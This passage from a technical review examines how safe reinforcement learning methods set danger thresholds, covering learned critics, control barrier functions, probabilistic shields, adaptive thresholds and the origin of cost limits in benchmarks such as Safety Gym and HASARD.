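They tuned γ and ε for each task, choosing the values with the highest ratio of successes to violations, after adding 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero. The ratio is convenient for comparing methods but doesn't limit the number of violations. An agent with 1,000 successes and 100 violations scores 9.9, slightly better than the 9.2 for an agent with 100 successes and 10 violations. They then used the same γ and ε for the rival methods that have a critic, so that all the critics had the same training, and tuned the rivals' penalties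 separately. This keeps the comparison consistent, but nobody chose the thresholds to suit the rivals.

By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times better on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. In a sensitivity test with γ held fixed, it kept violations fairly low over a range of ε values, but the test covered only one task, in which a robot lifts a block without toppling its neighbours. If the estimate jumps from near 0 to near 1 as the gripper approaches a block, ε values of 0.2 and 0.6 would trigger the recovery policy at almost the same moment. The choice of ε would matter more on a task where risk builds up slowly.

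Thananjeyan and colleagues also found that on most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. They find this encouraging because the critic had predicted the danger, and a system could use the same signal to call a human. But it could also mean that the threshold was too high and the recovery policy took over too late, as with the short radius in Cart-Pole. A human called at that moment might be no more likely to prevent the violation.

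The critic needs examples of failure before it can predict failure, so the researchers deliberately drove the robot into obstacles or brought it close to toppling the blocks. They recorded 20,000 steps for the block task, although 1,000 turned out to be enough. Performance was much worse without this preparation. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), which adapts Recovery RL to simulated driving, instead has a warm-up stage in which the critic learns but the threshold has no effect. The agent is unprotected during this stage, so warm-up is suitable only where crashes do no damage.

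### A fixed threshold on a changing estimate

Suppose the threshold ε is 0.2, and a critic estimates the risk of a certain manoeuvre at 0.4 early in training and 0.1 later. The system blocks the manoeuvre at first and then allows it. The critic's output alone doesn't show why the estimate fell. The robot may have learned to brake, making the manoeuvre safer, in which case the threshold worked as intended. If the danger is the same as before and only the estimate has changed, one of the two decisions was wrong.

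*Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents D-ATACOM, a method in which a network estimates the total future violation from each state as a bell curve. The method then uses the known equations of the robot's motion to adjust each action so that the curve's CVaR, the mean of its worst part, stays at or below a threshold δ. Ideally δ would be zero, but no state would qualify because the mean the network predicts is always above zero.

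The same δ can exclude a state at first and allow it later, even if the expected violation stays the same. For the worst tenth of a bell curve, the CVaR is the mean plus about 1.75 times the standard deviation. If the network predicts an expected violation of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the CVaR is about 0.23, which is above a δ of 0.20. If more data lowers the standard deviation to 0.05, the CVaR falls to about 0.14 and the state is allowed.

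Günster and colleagues compared several fixed values of δ on simulated air hockey, where a robot arm with three joints has to hit a puck into a goal without touching the sides of the table or exceeding its joint limits. With a high δ, the arm explored freely but violated the constraints more. Lower, stricter values limited exploration so much that the arm learned the game slowly. They also slowed its progress towards safe behaviour, because the network was trained on too few situations to learn where the danger was.

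Their alternative adjusts δ after every episode by comparing the network's estimates with the cost that actually followed. The update pushes δ roughly towards

δ = allowed cost + average of (estimated cost − actual cost)

If the network predicts a cost of 3 where the actual cost is 1, and the designer allows 0.5, the threshold δ moves towards 2.5. The threshold is therefore looser when the network overestimates danger and tighter when it underestimates it. In air hockey, δ started high and settled at a lower value, which balanced learning and safety better than the fixed values did. The results appear only as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to determine.

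The adjustment can cancel other safety settings. The designer also chooses how much of the bell curve's tail the CVaR covers, and a smaller tail should make the robot more cautious. On a navigation task with δ fixed, it did. In air hockey with δ adjusting itself, costs were about the same for every setting, and the choice mattered mainly early in training. This follows from the update, because a more pessimistic estimate raises the average gap between estimated and actual cost, and δ rises with it. (Günster and colleagues add that safety barely conflicts with winning in this game, which would also make the settings look alike.)

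The designer still has to choose the allowed cost, and a poor choice can be as damaging as a poor δ. On a cart-pole task with a limit on the pole's angle, the agent could not keep its cost as low as 0.1 or 5. With those limits, δ fell towards zero, and the agent balanced the pole where it started and never moved to its target. The researchers chose 40 for their main results after a search. They point out that an agent which gives up the task may be preferable where safety is critical.

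*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) reports a similar pattern in an agent that plans. The system, SPOWL, learns a world model, a network that predicts the results of a sequence of actions. It simulates many three-step plans and adds an estimate of the cost that will come after them. The usual approach is to discard every plan whose predicted cost is above a fixed threshold and choose the best of the rest. The researchers tried thresholds of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 25.

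The lowest thresholds stopped the agent from learning much, and higher ones led to a steep rise in violations. The policy was unsafe early in training, so nearly every plan had a predicted cost above the threshold. Returns started to rise only once the predicted costs had dropped below it. A threshold of 5 therefore nearly banned exploration at the start but restricted it only mildly later.

They also tried counting only the cost predicted within the three steps. The early predictions were then too low instead of too high, because the world model had seen few unsafe steps and rarely predicted any. The agents learned the task faster but needed much lower thresholds to stay safe, which cut their returns. With this estimate, a threshold of 1 allows one unsafe step in every three, or about 70 in an episode of 200 steps. With the longer estimate, the same threshold limits the total discounted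 future cost.

SPOWL replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison. Alongside the planner, it trains an ordinary policy under a strict cost limit of 0.1. At each step it predicts the average cost and reward of the plans this policy would follow, and accepts another plan only if its predicted cost is no higher and its predicted reward no lower than these averages. If the world model overestimates every cost by the same amount, the result of the comparison doesn't change.

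On the PointGoal1 task, the full system had a return of 26.9 and a cost of 1.5 after five million steps, while a similar planner with no safety measures had a return of 27.5 and a cost of 52.3. On the more crowded PointGoal2, the difference in return was larger, with 13.7 for the full system and 27.4 for the planner without safety measures. These results don't isolate the effect of the threshold, because the full system can also bypass the planner and follow the policy.

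Of the two adaptive rules, D-ATACOM's checks estimates against costs that have occurred, so a dangerous policy with accurate estimates doesn't get a looser threshold. SPOWL's checks estimates only against other estimates, so when its ordinary policy is dangerous, as it is early in training, requiring a plan to be "no worse than the policy" still permits dangerous plans. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur at that stage. For a robot that learns in the real world, D-ATACOM's rule seems better, although it too needs some violations to learn from.

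### Training a policy against the estimate

The danger estimate can change because the network learns or the policy improves, but a policy can also learn to get low estimates without becoming safer. Training favours actions with low predicted danger, which include both safe actions and dangerous ones for which the critic's estimate is too low.

Suppose a robot has ten possible actions, each with a true risk of 0.3. The critic's estimates are right on average but have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the threshold ε is 0.2. An action picked at random passes the threshold about 16% of the time. If the policy has learned to pick the action with the lowest estimate, that action passes about 82% of the time, though its true risk is still 0.3. Searching over more actions makes this worse, because the lowest estimate is then further below the true risk.

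Something like this may explain a weak result for Recovery RL. Thananjeyan and colleagues built the recovery policy in two ways. One version is a network trained directly to minimise the critic's output. The other predicts several steps ahead with a learned model of the robot's surroundings and picks the actions with the lowest total estimate over those steps. Both did well on the navigation tasks, but the directly trained version did much worse on the block-lifting tasks. The researchers suspect, but didn't test separately, that errors in the critic affect planning less. That makes sense, since a single wrong estimate can make the trained network choose a bad action, while the planner adds up estimates for several states, and these are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

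Latyshev and colleagues tried training SPOWL's five cost networks towards the lowest, the highest or the average of their five estimates of future cost. Using the lowest led to dangerous violations and using the highest reduced returns, so they chose the average. For example, if the true cost is 10 and the five estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3, the lowest will be about 6.5 on average and the highest about 13.5. A threshold of 8 would then allow the action based on the lowest estimate and block it based on the highest. Recovery RL is more cautious and uses the higher of two critics' estimates.

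Training the policy also changes which states the agent visits, so a critic can become less accurate even if it stays the same. A penalty that changes behaviour more strongly may therefore make the examples it is based on less applicable. Lipton and colleagues' main guarantee for an imperfect fear model assumes that the model was trained on the states the agent now visits. In an appendix, they add a term for the case where it wasn't, which grows with λ and with how far the visited states have shifted since the model was trained.

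If the critic keeps learning, experience corrects some of these errors. When a robot crashes after a misjudged action, training on that crash raises the danger estimate for the action. But this correction requires a crash, and as crashes become rare the critic can forget them, as the DQN did in Adventure Seeker. Günster and colleagues therefore store unsafe experiences separately and include some in every round of training, to keep the network from underestimating danger.

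*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finishes training the critic before training the recovery policy against it. This gives the policy a stable target, but any errors in the critic go uncorrected, and the policy can learn to exploit them. The classifier in the Sidewalk study was also fixed, and it was trained on only 76 examples. An agent could reduce its penalty by keeping away from the road or by finding views of the road that didn't resemble those examples.

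*SEVI* (2026) addresses the problem by adding a threshold on uncertainty. Its critic outputs a predicted risk and a measure of its own uncertainty, which should be high for actions unlike those in its training data. The recovery policy takes over if either number exceeds its threshold, and the researchers calibrate both thresholds on recorded data held back from training. They also train the recovery policy to stay close to corrective actions demonstrated by people, which makes it less likely to choose actions that the critic misjudges. However, the uncertainty is also an estimate, and it can be low even when the predicted risk is wrong.

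A falling number of interventions is therefore hard to interpret. If the recovery policy took over in 20% of steps at the start of training and in 2% at the end, the task policy may have learned to avoid danger, or it may have learned which dangerous actions the critic misses. Lowering ε doesn't show which happened, because the threshold still applies to the same faulty estimates. Finding out requires counting the actual violations, preferably in episodes that neither the policy nor the critic has learned from.

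## Thresholds in shields, barriers and safe sets

With a model of the machine, engineers can calculate danger directly. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the model can be a single formula. A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a stops in a distance of

v² / (2a)

At 6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road, this is 33 m from 20 m/s and 8 m from 10 m/s.

Suppose a shield brakes a car as hard as it can once the gap to an obstacle falls to 20 m. A car travelling at 20 m/s still hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s, while one travelling at 10 m/s stops with nearly 12 m to spare. The threshold is too loose for the faster car and stricter than necessary for the slower one. Raising it to 33 m makes both cars safe, but the slower one then stops 25 m short of the obstacle.

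The fault is in what the shield measures. It can instead calculate

h = gap − v² / (2a)

and keep h at or above zero. The threshold is now zero at every speed, although the gap it requires grows with the square of the speed.

### How fast a margin may shrink

A shield that waits until h reaches zero lets the car drive at full speed and then brakes as hard as possible. A control barrier function avoids this by also limiting how fast h may fall:

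dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive rate that the designer chooses. When h is large it may fall quickly, but at zero it may not fall at all, so h never becomes negative for a car that starts with h above zero. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the usual way to enforce this. At each moment, a filter carries out the action closest to the one the policy proposed, among those that satisfy the condition. The definition requires every state to have at least one such action.

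For the car, with u as the braking rate, the condition works out as

u ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

At 20 m/s with a gap of 43 m, h is 10 m. If α is 1 per second, the car has to brake at 3 m/s², half its maximum. The filter first intervenes when h falls to v/α, so α determines how early the car starts to slow down.

| α (per second) | Gap at which a car doing 20 m/s starts to brake |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 133 m |
| 0.5 | 73 m |
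| 1 | 53 m |
| 5 | 37 m |

If the model is right, the car avoids the obstacle with all of these values. The safety results in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* hold for any valid choice, including curves in place of the straight line αh, so they don't determine which α to use. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that people often use the straight line in practice. A low α gives a smooth ride and some protection against delays, but slows the car long before it needs to stop.

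The assumed braking rate a matters more for safety. If the road is wet and the car can only manage 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. With a filter set to 6 m/s² that brakes only when h reaches zero, the car starts braking 33 m from the obstacle and hits it at 11.5 m/s. The designer can assume 4 m/s² all year and accept longer gaps on dry days. They can also subtract a fixed 2 m from h, which leaves a margin when the car stops but is far too small to make up for a wet road.

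The condition also has to involve something the controls can change immediately. If h = gap − 20, h changes at a rate of −v, and braking doesn't change v instantly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this problem, where a filter can't enforce the condition even if the controls have unlimited power, and points to extended barrier functions as a solution. For the car, including v² in h solves it.

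A filter can also keep a machine safe but stop it from doing its job. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies three side effects of this kind: unintended resting points, unbounded paths, and endless cycles. An unintended resting point occurs, for example, when an obstacle stands exactly between a robot and its goal. The policy keeps commanding forward motion, the filter keeps cancelling it, and the robot stays where it is. Loosening the threshold would only change where the robot gets stuck.

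### Reachable sets

A state can be acceptable even when failure can no longer be avoided from it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* therefore separates the allowable set, which for a car is every state in which it hasn't hit anything, from a smaller set that the system can stay inside for good. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) likewise has the designer choose a set within the allowable states and keep the system there. The largest possible choice is the set of all states from which failure can still be avoided. Engineers find it by reachability analysis, which works backwards from failure.

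An invented example shows the method. A car moves along a row of cells towards a wall at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and then it moves that many cells. The first pass marks the states in which the car hits the wall even if it brakes, which are speed 2 or 3 with no free cells and speed 3 with one. The second pass marks states in which every move either hits the wall or leads to a marked state. This adds only speed 3 with two free cells, because braking to 2 uses up both cells and leaves the car at speed 2 with none. A third pass finds nothing new. The car therefore needs at least one free cell at speed 2 and three at speed 3.

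Those distances follow from what the designer chose to count as failure and how well the designer assumed the car brakes. The designer would also have to choose how large a disturbance to allow for, such as a gust of wind or a patch of ice. Assuming a larger disturbance shrinks the safe set and makes the shield intervene earlier. A shield built on the largest safe set does not intervene until the last possible moment, which gives the agent the most freedom to learn, but its interventions can be violent.

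The calculation is often too large to carry out. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 states for two variables, such as a gap and a speed, but a trillion for six. Designers of complex machines therefore often settle for a smaller set that they can describe with a formula, or train a network to approximate the boundary. The approximated boundary then needs a statistical correction for the network's errors.

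### Absolute and relative rules

Some systems have no set of completely safe states because they contain random elements, such as other drivers, slippery floors or ghosts in a maze. For these systems, a probabilistic shield calculates each action's chance of leading to failure, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. It can compare this chance with an absolute threshold or with the chance for the safest available action.

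Suppose a robot in a crowded corridor has three possible actions, which lead to a collision with probabilities of 10%, 15% and 40%. An absolute rule that allows a collision probability of at most 5% rules out all three. A relative rule could allow any action whose chance of staying safe is at least 0.9 times that of the safest action. The safest action has a 90% chance, so the threshold is 81%, and the robot may take either of the first two actions.

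Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, define their relative rule on the chance of failure instead. An action passes if

δ × (its chance of failure) ≤ the lowest chance of failure among the available actions

Only the safest actions pass at δ = 1, and all actions pass at δ = 0. At δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as dangerous as the safest one. In the crowded corridor, this setting also allows the first two actions, but the two relative rules behave very differently elsewhere.

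| Situation | Chances of collision | Absolute rule, at most 5% | At least 0.9 × the best chance of staying safe | At most twice the lowest chance of collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 0.1%, 0.3%, 4% | all three | all three | first only |
| Crowded corridor | 10%, 15%, 40% | none | first two | first two |
| Nearly trapped | 60%, 75%, 100% | none | first only | all three |

The rule in the last column is strictest when there is hardly any danger. If the safest action has no risk, the rule forbids every action that has any. When the robot is nearly trapped, the rule allows an action that is certain to cause a collision. A designer who uses a relative rule therefore needs to check it at both extremes, and could combine it with an absolute rule.

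Jansen and colleagues chose a relative rule because in some states every action is risky, and an absolute threshold could leave the agent with no allowed action. They tested it on the game PAC-MAN, with a shield that looked ten steps ahead. In a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. With three ghosts the figures were 7% and 1%, and in the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield. Ten steps were too few to detect that the ghosts were surrounding the player. The tables don't compare different values of δ, so they don't help anyone choose one.

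In these tests, the shield also lowered δ to allow more actions when the agent stopped making progress, and restored it once the agent moved on. This prevents deadlock, but an agent may be stuck because the way ahead is dangerous.

### Why small risks can exceed the limit together

A threshold on each action doesn't limit the risk of the whole episode. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its shield ignores past risk. The shield will therefore let an agent that survives a 4% risk take another, and the chance of failing over ten such risks is about 34%.

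Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that a shield can't always keep an agent within a limit on the probability of failure without interfering with policies that already meet the limit. Their example amounts to a robot that enters a left or a right corridor, each with probability 0.5. Both corridors have a short cut that always ends in a crash, and the probability of a crash must be at most 0.5. A robot that takes the short cut in only one of the corridors meets the limit, but one that takes it in both always crashes. When the robot is in the left corridor, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right one. If the shield allows both short cuts, it allows a policy that always crashes, and if it blocks either, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

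Heck and colleagues keep the guarantee but give the agent less freedom. Their online shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it checks the actions the agent tried to take and permits those that would keep even the worst policy the shield then allows within the limit. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also builds its shield for an overall limit. It adds to each state the amount of risk the agent may still take, much like the running cost allowance that Wachi and colleagues describe.

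The difference was large in a power-management task, where a device tries to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. A greedy agent failed 47.9% of the time. A shield that checked each action separately did not change this, because it blocked nothing at overall limits of 1%, 5% and 20%. At the same limits, the online shield reduced failures to 1.0%, 4.7% and 6.2%, and still allowed between 79% and 87% of the agent's choices. A classical shield, which permits no avoidable risk, allowed 77%. These guarantees require an exact model of the task, including all its probabilities.

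### A fixed threshold on a model that improves

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) drops part of that requirement. Its shield starts with the possible transitions between states but not their probabilities. It keeps a range for each probability and narrows the range as the agent gathers experience. Suppose the threshold is 20% and an action's risk of failure is somewhere between 10% and 30%. A cautious shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the 10% figure and allows it.

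The user sets a fixed threshold θ, which is 5% over the next 100 steps in the main experiments. If no action meets it, the shield allows any action whose chance of staying safe is within one percentage point of the best. In the crowded corridor above, this rule would allow only the first action. The shield recalculates everything every 1,000 episodes.

Brorholt and colleagues tested this in five small simulated environments, repeating each setting 100 times. In one, called gravity, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can drag it in. The final policy failed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in about 4% with the adaptive shield. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, however, the failure rate with the shield was 8.3%, above the 5% threshold. The shield there mostly fell back on its second rule, because it rarely found an action that met the first.

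The number of steps that the shield looks ahead mattered enormously, as these results at the same 5% threshold show.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: return (unsafe episodes) | Gravity: return (unsafe episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 (40.1%) | 24.61 (47.1%) |
| 25 | 9.57 (40.1%) | 22.16 (21.5%) |
| 75 | 9.57 (40.1%) | 13.55 (6.9%) |
| 100 | 5.12 (0.0%) | 8.27 (4.0%) |
| 200 | 5.12 (0.0%) | 1.24 (1.5%) |

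In crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding risky one, then follows it for 100 steps. A shield that looks 75 steps ahead lets the agent take the risky road every time. Most of the danger presumably lies near the end of that road. If it were spread evenly, a 12-step lookahead would have shown a risk of about 6% and blocked the road, but the agent still took it at that setting. A 5% threshold therefore means little without the number of steps it covers, just as a cost limit means little without the length of the episode.

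More frequent updates didn't reliably help. When the shield was recalculated every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the aircraft's failure rate was 12.9% instead of 7.0%. In gravity, the failure rate was 0.0% instead of 8.2%, but the return was much lower. A cautious shield could also keep the agent on a mediocre route. The agent visits the first tolerable route so often that its risk becomes well known, while a better route that it has barely tried still has a wide range of estimated risk and looks dangerous. To counter this, the agent takes a random action on 5% of steps without the shield checking it, which would be hard to accept on a real aircraft.

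### Spending a budget step by step

The Constraint Projection Safety Shield (CPSS) moves the threshold itself. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a total cost budget for the episode and divides what is left of it by the number of steps left:

threshold = g × (remaining budget) / (remaining steps)

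The factor g is at most 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the policy's action has a predicted cost above the threshold, the shield replaces it with a safer one.

The shield's threshold falls only if the traffic factor lowers it or an action uses more of the budget than predicted, although Tomashevskiy describes the shield as tightening while the budget runs down. With a budget of 10 and 40 steps to go, the threshold is 0.25 when g is 1. If the next action uses the full 0.25, 9.75 remains for 39 steps and the threshold stays at 0.25. If the action uses less, the threshold rises. A car that uses none of its budget for 39 steps may use all 10 on the last one.

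The effect is stranger when each step costs either 0 or 1, as it does for the marked-zone robot. With its usual budget of 25, the threshold would start at 0.025, which would keep the robot out of the zones completely. The threshold would reach 1 only when about 25 steps remained, and the robot could then spend all of them in a zone. Dividing a budget this way makes sense only for costs that vary by degree, such as the closeness to other vehicles that CPSS uses.

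The experiments covered merging, motorway driving, crossing a junction and driving round a track, each under four levels of change in the traffic. Adding the shield to the same policy reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The experiments did not include a shield with a fixed threshold, so they do not show whether moving the threshold helped. The benefit also varied, and in merging traffic with the most change, the shield reduced the collision rate only from 2.5% to 2.0%.

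Another reason for caution is that the appendix lists the same standard deviation for the collision rate, the proximity risk and the minimum distance in nearly every setting. Such different measurements are very unlikely to vary by the same amount, so somebody should rerun the experiments before relying on the numbers.

### Tightening when conditions change quickly

In Tomashevskiy's *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the threshold tightens when the surroundings are about to change faster than the agent can cope with. One network summarises the current traffic, and another predicts that summary a short time ahead. The size of the predicted change, divided by the size of change from which the agent has recovered before, gives a ratio ρ. The threshold on predicted danger is then

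τ = τ₀ − k × max(0, ρ − 1)

where τ₀ is the normal threshold and k sets how strongly it reacts. With invented values of τ₀ = 0.2 and k = 0.1, the threshold stays at 0.2 while ρ is 1 or less, falls to 0.15 at ρ = 1.5, and reaches zero at ρ = 3. If no action passes, the car carries out a conservative fallback.

The experiment ran each version with ten seeds in merging traffic whose behavior could change at every step. One version used ρ to add a penalty to the reward, one used it to tighten the shield, and the full method did both.

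| Version | Violations in the 1,000 steps after a change | Worst 1,000-step stretch | Violations 3,000–5,000 steps after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.9% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Penalty only | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Both | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The full method did best just after a change, though its margin over the shield alone was within the uncertainty. The shield alone did better on the other two measures. The traffic changed on about half of all steps, so each 1,000-step window contained about 500 changes, and the first column can't show how well the agent recovers from any one of them. As with CPSS, the evaluation didn't include a shield with a threshold fixed at τ₀, and Tomashevskiy acknowledges that it doesn't fully analyse how well the car performed its task.

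### Fixed rules and moving ones

Tomashevskiy argues for moving thresholds because a margin that is adequate in light traffic may be dangerous in heavy traffic, while one strict enough for heavy traffic wastes time everywhere else. This is a sound objection to a fixed 20 m gap, but a weaker one to a fixed rule that takes speed into account. When designers know what makes a situation more dangerous, they can usually put it into the rule. For example, a car that detects rain can lower the assumed deceleration a in the stopping formula from 6 to 4 m/s², an easily checked change that raises the required gap at 20 m/s from 33 to 50 m.

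Moving thresholds are much harder to check than fixed ones. After a crash, an investigator who knows the gap, the speed and the assumed braking rate can work out whether the stopping rule allowed the car to continue. With CPSS, they would also need the cost so far, the steps remaining and the recent traffic density, because the same manoeuvre at the same gap and speed may be forbidden early in a journey and allowed at the end. With the adjustment-speed rule, they would need both networks and a record of what had just happened to the car. Testers have the same difficulty, because the shield may allow a manoeuvre in one test and block it in the next.

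Someone still has to choose numbers for a moving threshold. The adjustment-speed rule needs τ₀, k, a prediction horizon, a definition of recovery and a cut-off for how large a change counts as manageable. Each of these affects how much danger the rule allows, and most are harder to explain to a regulator than a distance.

Moving thresholds may still be worth using where nobody can write down what makes a situation dangerous, such as a change in how other people drive. The evidence for them is thin so far, because neither of Tomashevskiy's papers compares one with a well-chosen fixed threshold. Until somebody does, the safer design is a threshold that can tighten but never rise above a fixed ceiling. The adjustment-speed rule already works this way, so a tester can examine the car at τ₀ and treat that as its loosest setting. CPSS could do the same by capping its threshold at the starting value,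 which is 0.25 in the example with a budget of 10. The car would then lose any budget it had saved by driving carefully, but it could no longer use all of that budget on the last step.

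## Where the limits in benchmarks come from

Ray and colleagues introduced the cost limit of 25 with Safety Gym. They list it among their training settings, alongside neural network size and the number of steps per batch, and give no reason for choosing it. So many researchers train agents to this limit that it looks like a safety standard.

Safety Gym defines which events incur a cost of 1 but sets no cost limit. Ray and colleagues needed a limit for their own experiments and used 25.

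### How 25 became the usual limit

Ray and colleagues applied the same limit to all eighteen tasks, although some are much more dangerous than others. Compared with an agent trained without a limit, PPO-Lagrangian kept 35% of the return on the nine tasks with fewer hazards and 13% on the nine more crowded ones. It kept none on the six tasks with a four-legged robot, even though the same robot learned to walk well without a limit. Ray and colleagues conclude that researchers need better methods for teaching robots to walk safely. They may be right, but they tested only one limit, so they can't tell whether the method is weak or the limit was too strict for this robot.

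Joshua Achiam, one of the paper's three authors, used several limits in his thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They include 25 for a small robot heading for a goal, 50 for a car pressing buttons, and 200 for the four-legged robot pressing buttons. A limit of 200 allows the robot to spend one step in five doing something unsafe.

Ji and colleagues went back to a single limit of 25 when they tested their methods on Safety-Gymnasium in 2023. In their appendix, they explain how they set the multiplier's starting value, its learning rate and the PID terms, but not how they chose the cost limit. They may have kept 25 to make comparison easier, since they also checked their versions of CPO and other methods against older versions at that limit.

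By then, the limit applied to a much wider range of tasks. An agent trained with PPO and no limit had an average cost ranging from 32.7 on the safest task to 959.8 on the most dangerous. The last column of this table gives the highest return among constrained agents whose average cost was at most 25, as a share of the unconstrained agent's return.

| Task | Unconstrained cost | Cut needed to reach 25 | Best return within the limit |
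|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot pushes a box (DoggoPush1) | 32.7 | 24% | 53% |
| Small robot reaches goals (PointGoal1) | 48.2 | 48% | 72% |
| Car presses buttons (CarButton1) | 398.8 | 94% | 1% |
| Humanoid runs under a speed limit | 959.8 | 97% | 73% |

The limit of 25 is useful as a test because agents trained without a safety constraint exceed it on every task. But it is stricter on some tasks than on others, and the size of the required cut in violations doesn't show how strict it is. The humanoid had to eliminate 97% of its violations and kept most of its return, because it could run more slowly. The car had to eliminate a slightly smaller share and kept almost none of its return. It has to reach the right button without entering hazardous zones, touching moving obstacles or pressing the wrong button, and slowing down doesn't help much with that.

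### Limits taken from a reference agent

A researcher can train an agent without a limit and then set the limit at a fraction of that agent's cost, instead of copying a number. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) did this in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, which introduced the training method FOCOPS. They tested it on six simulated robots that earn reward by moving fast. The cost at each step was the robot's speed, so no particular speed counted as unsafe. They trained a PPO agent for a million steps and set the limit at half its cost, which gave limits from 20.14 for the humanoid to 151.99 for HalfCheetah.

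With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 151.99 corresponds to a steady speed of about 1.5. HalfCheetah could still go much faster for a while if it slowed down later.

Zhang and colleagues also tried limits of 25%, 50% and 75% of the unconstrained cost, which for HalfCheetah would be about 76, 152 and 228. They report that FOCOPS learned to meet all three levels, though they show these results only as curves. Testing three levels is a real improvement on testing one, because a method might work at a lenient limit and fail at a strict one. (For a second set of tasks, in which robots move around a circle, they used a limit of 50 throughout.)

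Using a fraction below 100% also guarantees that the limit is lower than the unconstrained agent's cost. But the limit then allows more danger when the reference agent is more dangerous, which is the opposite of what a safety rule should do. If Ji and colleagues had used half the unconstrained cost, the limit would have been 16 for the four-legged robot pushing a box and 480 for the humanoid. The humanoid could then have broken its speed limit on almost half its steps, only because an agent that ignored the speed limit broke it on nearly all of them.

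A reference agent can also determine what counts as unsafe. According to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation page *Safe Velocity*, each running robot's speed limit is half the maximum speed of a PPO agent trained for a million steps. Each step above that speed adds a cost of 1. The page lists the limits for two versions of the tasks.

| Robot | Speed limit in version 0 | Speed limit in version 1 |
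|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.048 | 0.228 |
| Hopper | 0.373 | 0.740 |
| Walker2d | 1.708 | 2.342 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.880 | 3.210 |
| Ant | 2.575 | 2.622 |
| Humanoid | 2.348 | 1.415 |

The page doesn't explain the changes, but the obvious reason is a new reference agent. Hopper's speed limit doubled and Swimmer's rose almost fivefold, while the humanoid's fell by 40%. A humanoid that ran at a steady speed of 2 for 1,000 steps would have a cost of 0 in the older version and 1,000 in the newer one. The cost limit would be 25 in both versions, which is another reason to check the hazard criterion before comparing results.

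The speed limit also largely determines how much return an agent has to give up. A robot that earns most of its reward from speed, and has to stay below half of a fast agent's speed, will lose roughly half its return however well it is trained. On these tasks, Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98% and return by 45% compared with PPO. They present this as an example of the trade-off between reward and safety, but the loss of return would have been much smaller with a limit set at 80% of the reference agent's speed.

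### Budgets tuned to each task in Doom

A researcher can also adjust the limit for each task until the test is difficult but possible. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) do this in *HASARD*, a benchmark of six scenarios built on the first-person shooter Doom. The agent sees the game through a first-person image of 160 by 120 pixels, and each episode lasts up to 2,100 steps, or one minute of play.

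| Scenario | What earns reward | What adds to the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | bringing weapons back to the starting zone | carrying more than the agent's capacity |
| Remedy Rush | collecting items that restore health | picking up poisonous items |
| Collateral Damage | hitting distant, moving enemies with rockets | harming neutral characters |
| Volcanic Venture | collecting items from platforms | standing on lava |
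| Precipice Plunge | climbing or jumping down into a cave | damage from falls |
| Detonator's Dilemma | blowing up barrels | harming neutral characters or itself |

A single limit for all six scenarios would make little sense because their costs measure different things, such as picking up poison in one and falling a long way in another. Worse behaviour also adds a higher cost. A long fall adds more than a short one, and a rocket adds more if it harms several neutral characters than if it harms one.

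Tomilin and colleagues gave each scenario its own default cost limit, which they call a budget. They chose each budget by experiment to make the task a substantial challenge while leaving some margin for error. They also designed the scenarios so that an agent can always avoid cost, and so that an agent within its budget can still get more reward by playing better. They want the benchmark to remain difficult as training methods improve.

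Each scenario also has three difficulty levels, which change the task as well as its settings. In Armament Burden, the agent can see the whole map at level 1. At level 2, obstacles hide the weapons and the delivery zone, and the agent has to jump onto raised surfaces. Level 3 adds decoys that weigh the agent down but earn nothing, and acid pits that carry a high cost. The agent can jump over the pits, but a heavy load may make its jump too short. A budget that was generous at level 1 could be very tight at level 3, so a result is meaningful only when reported with both the budget and the level.

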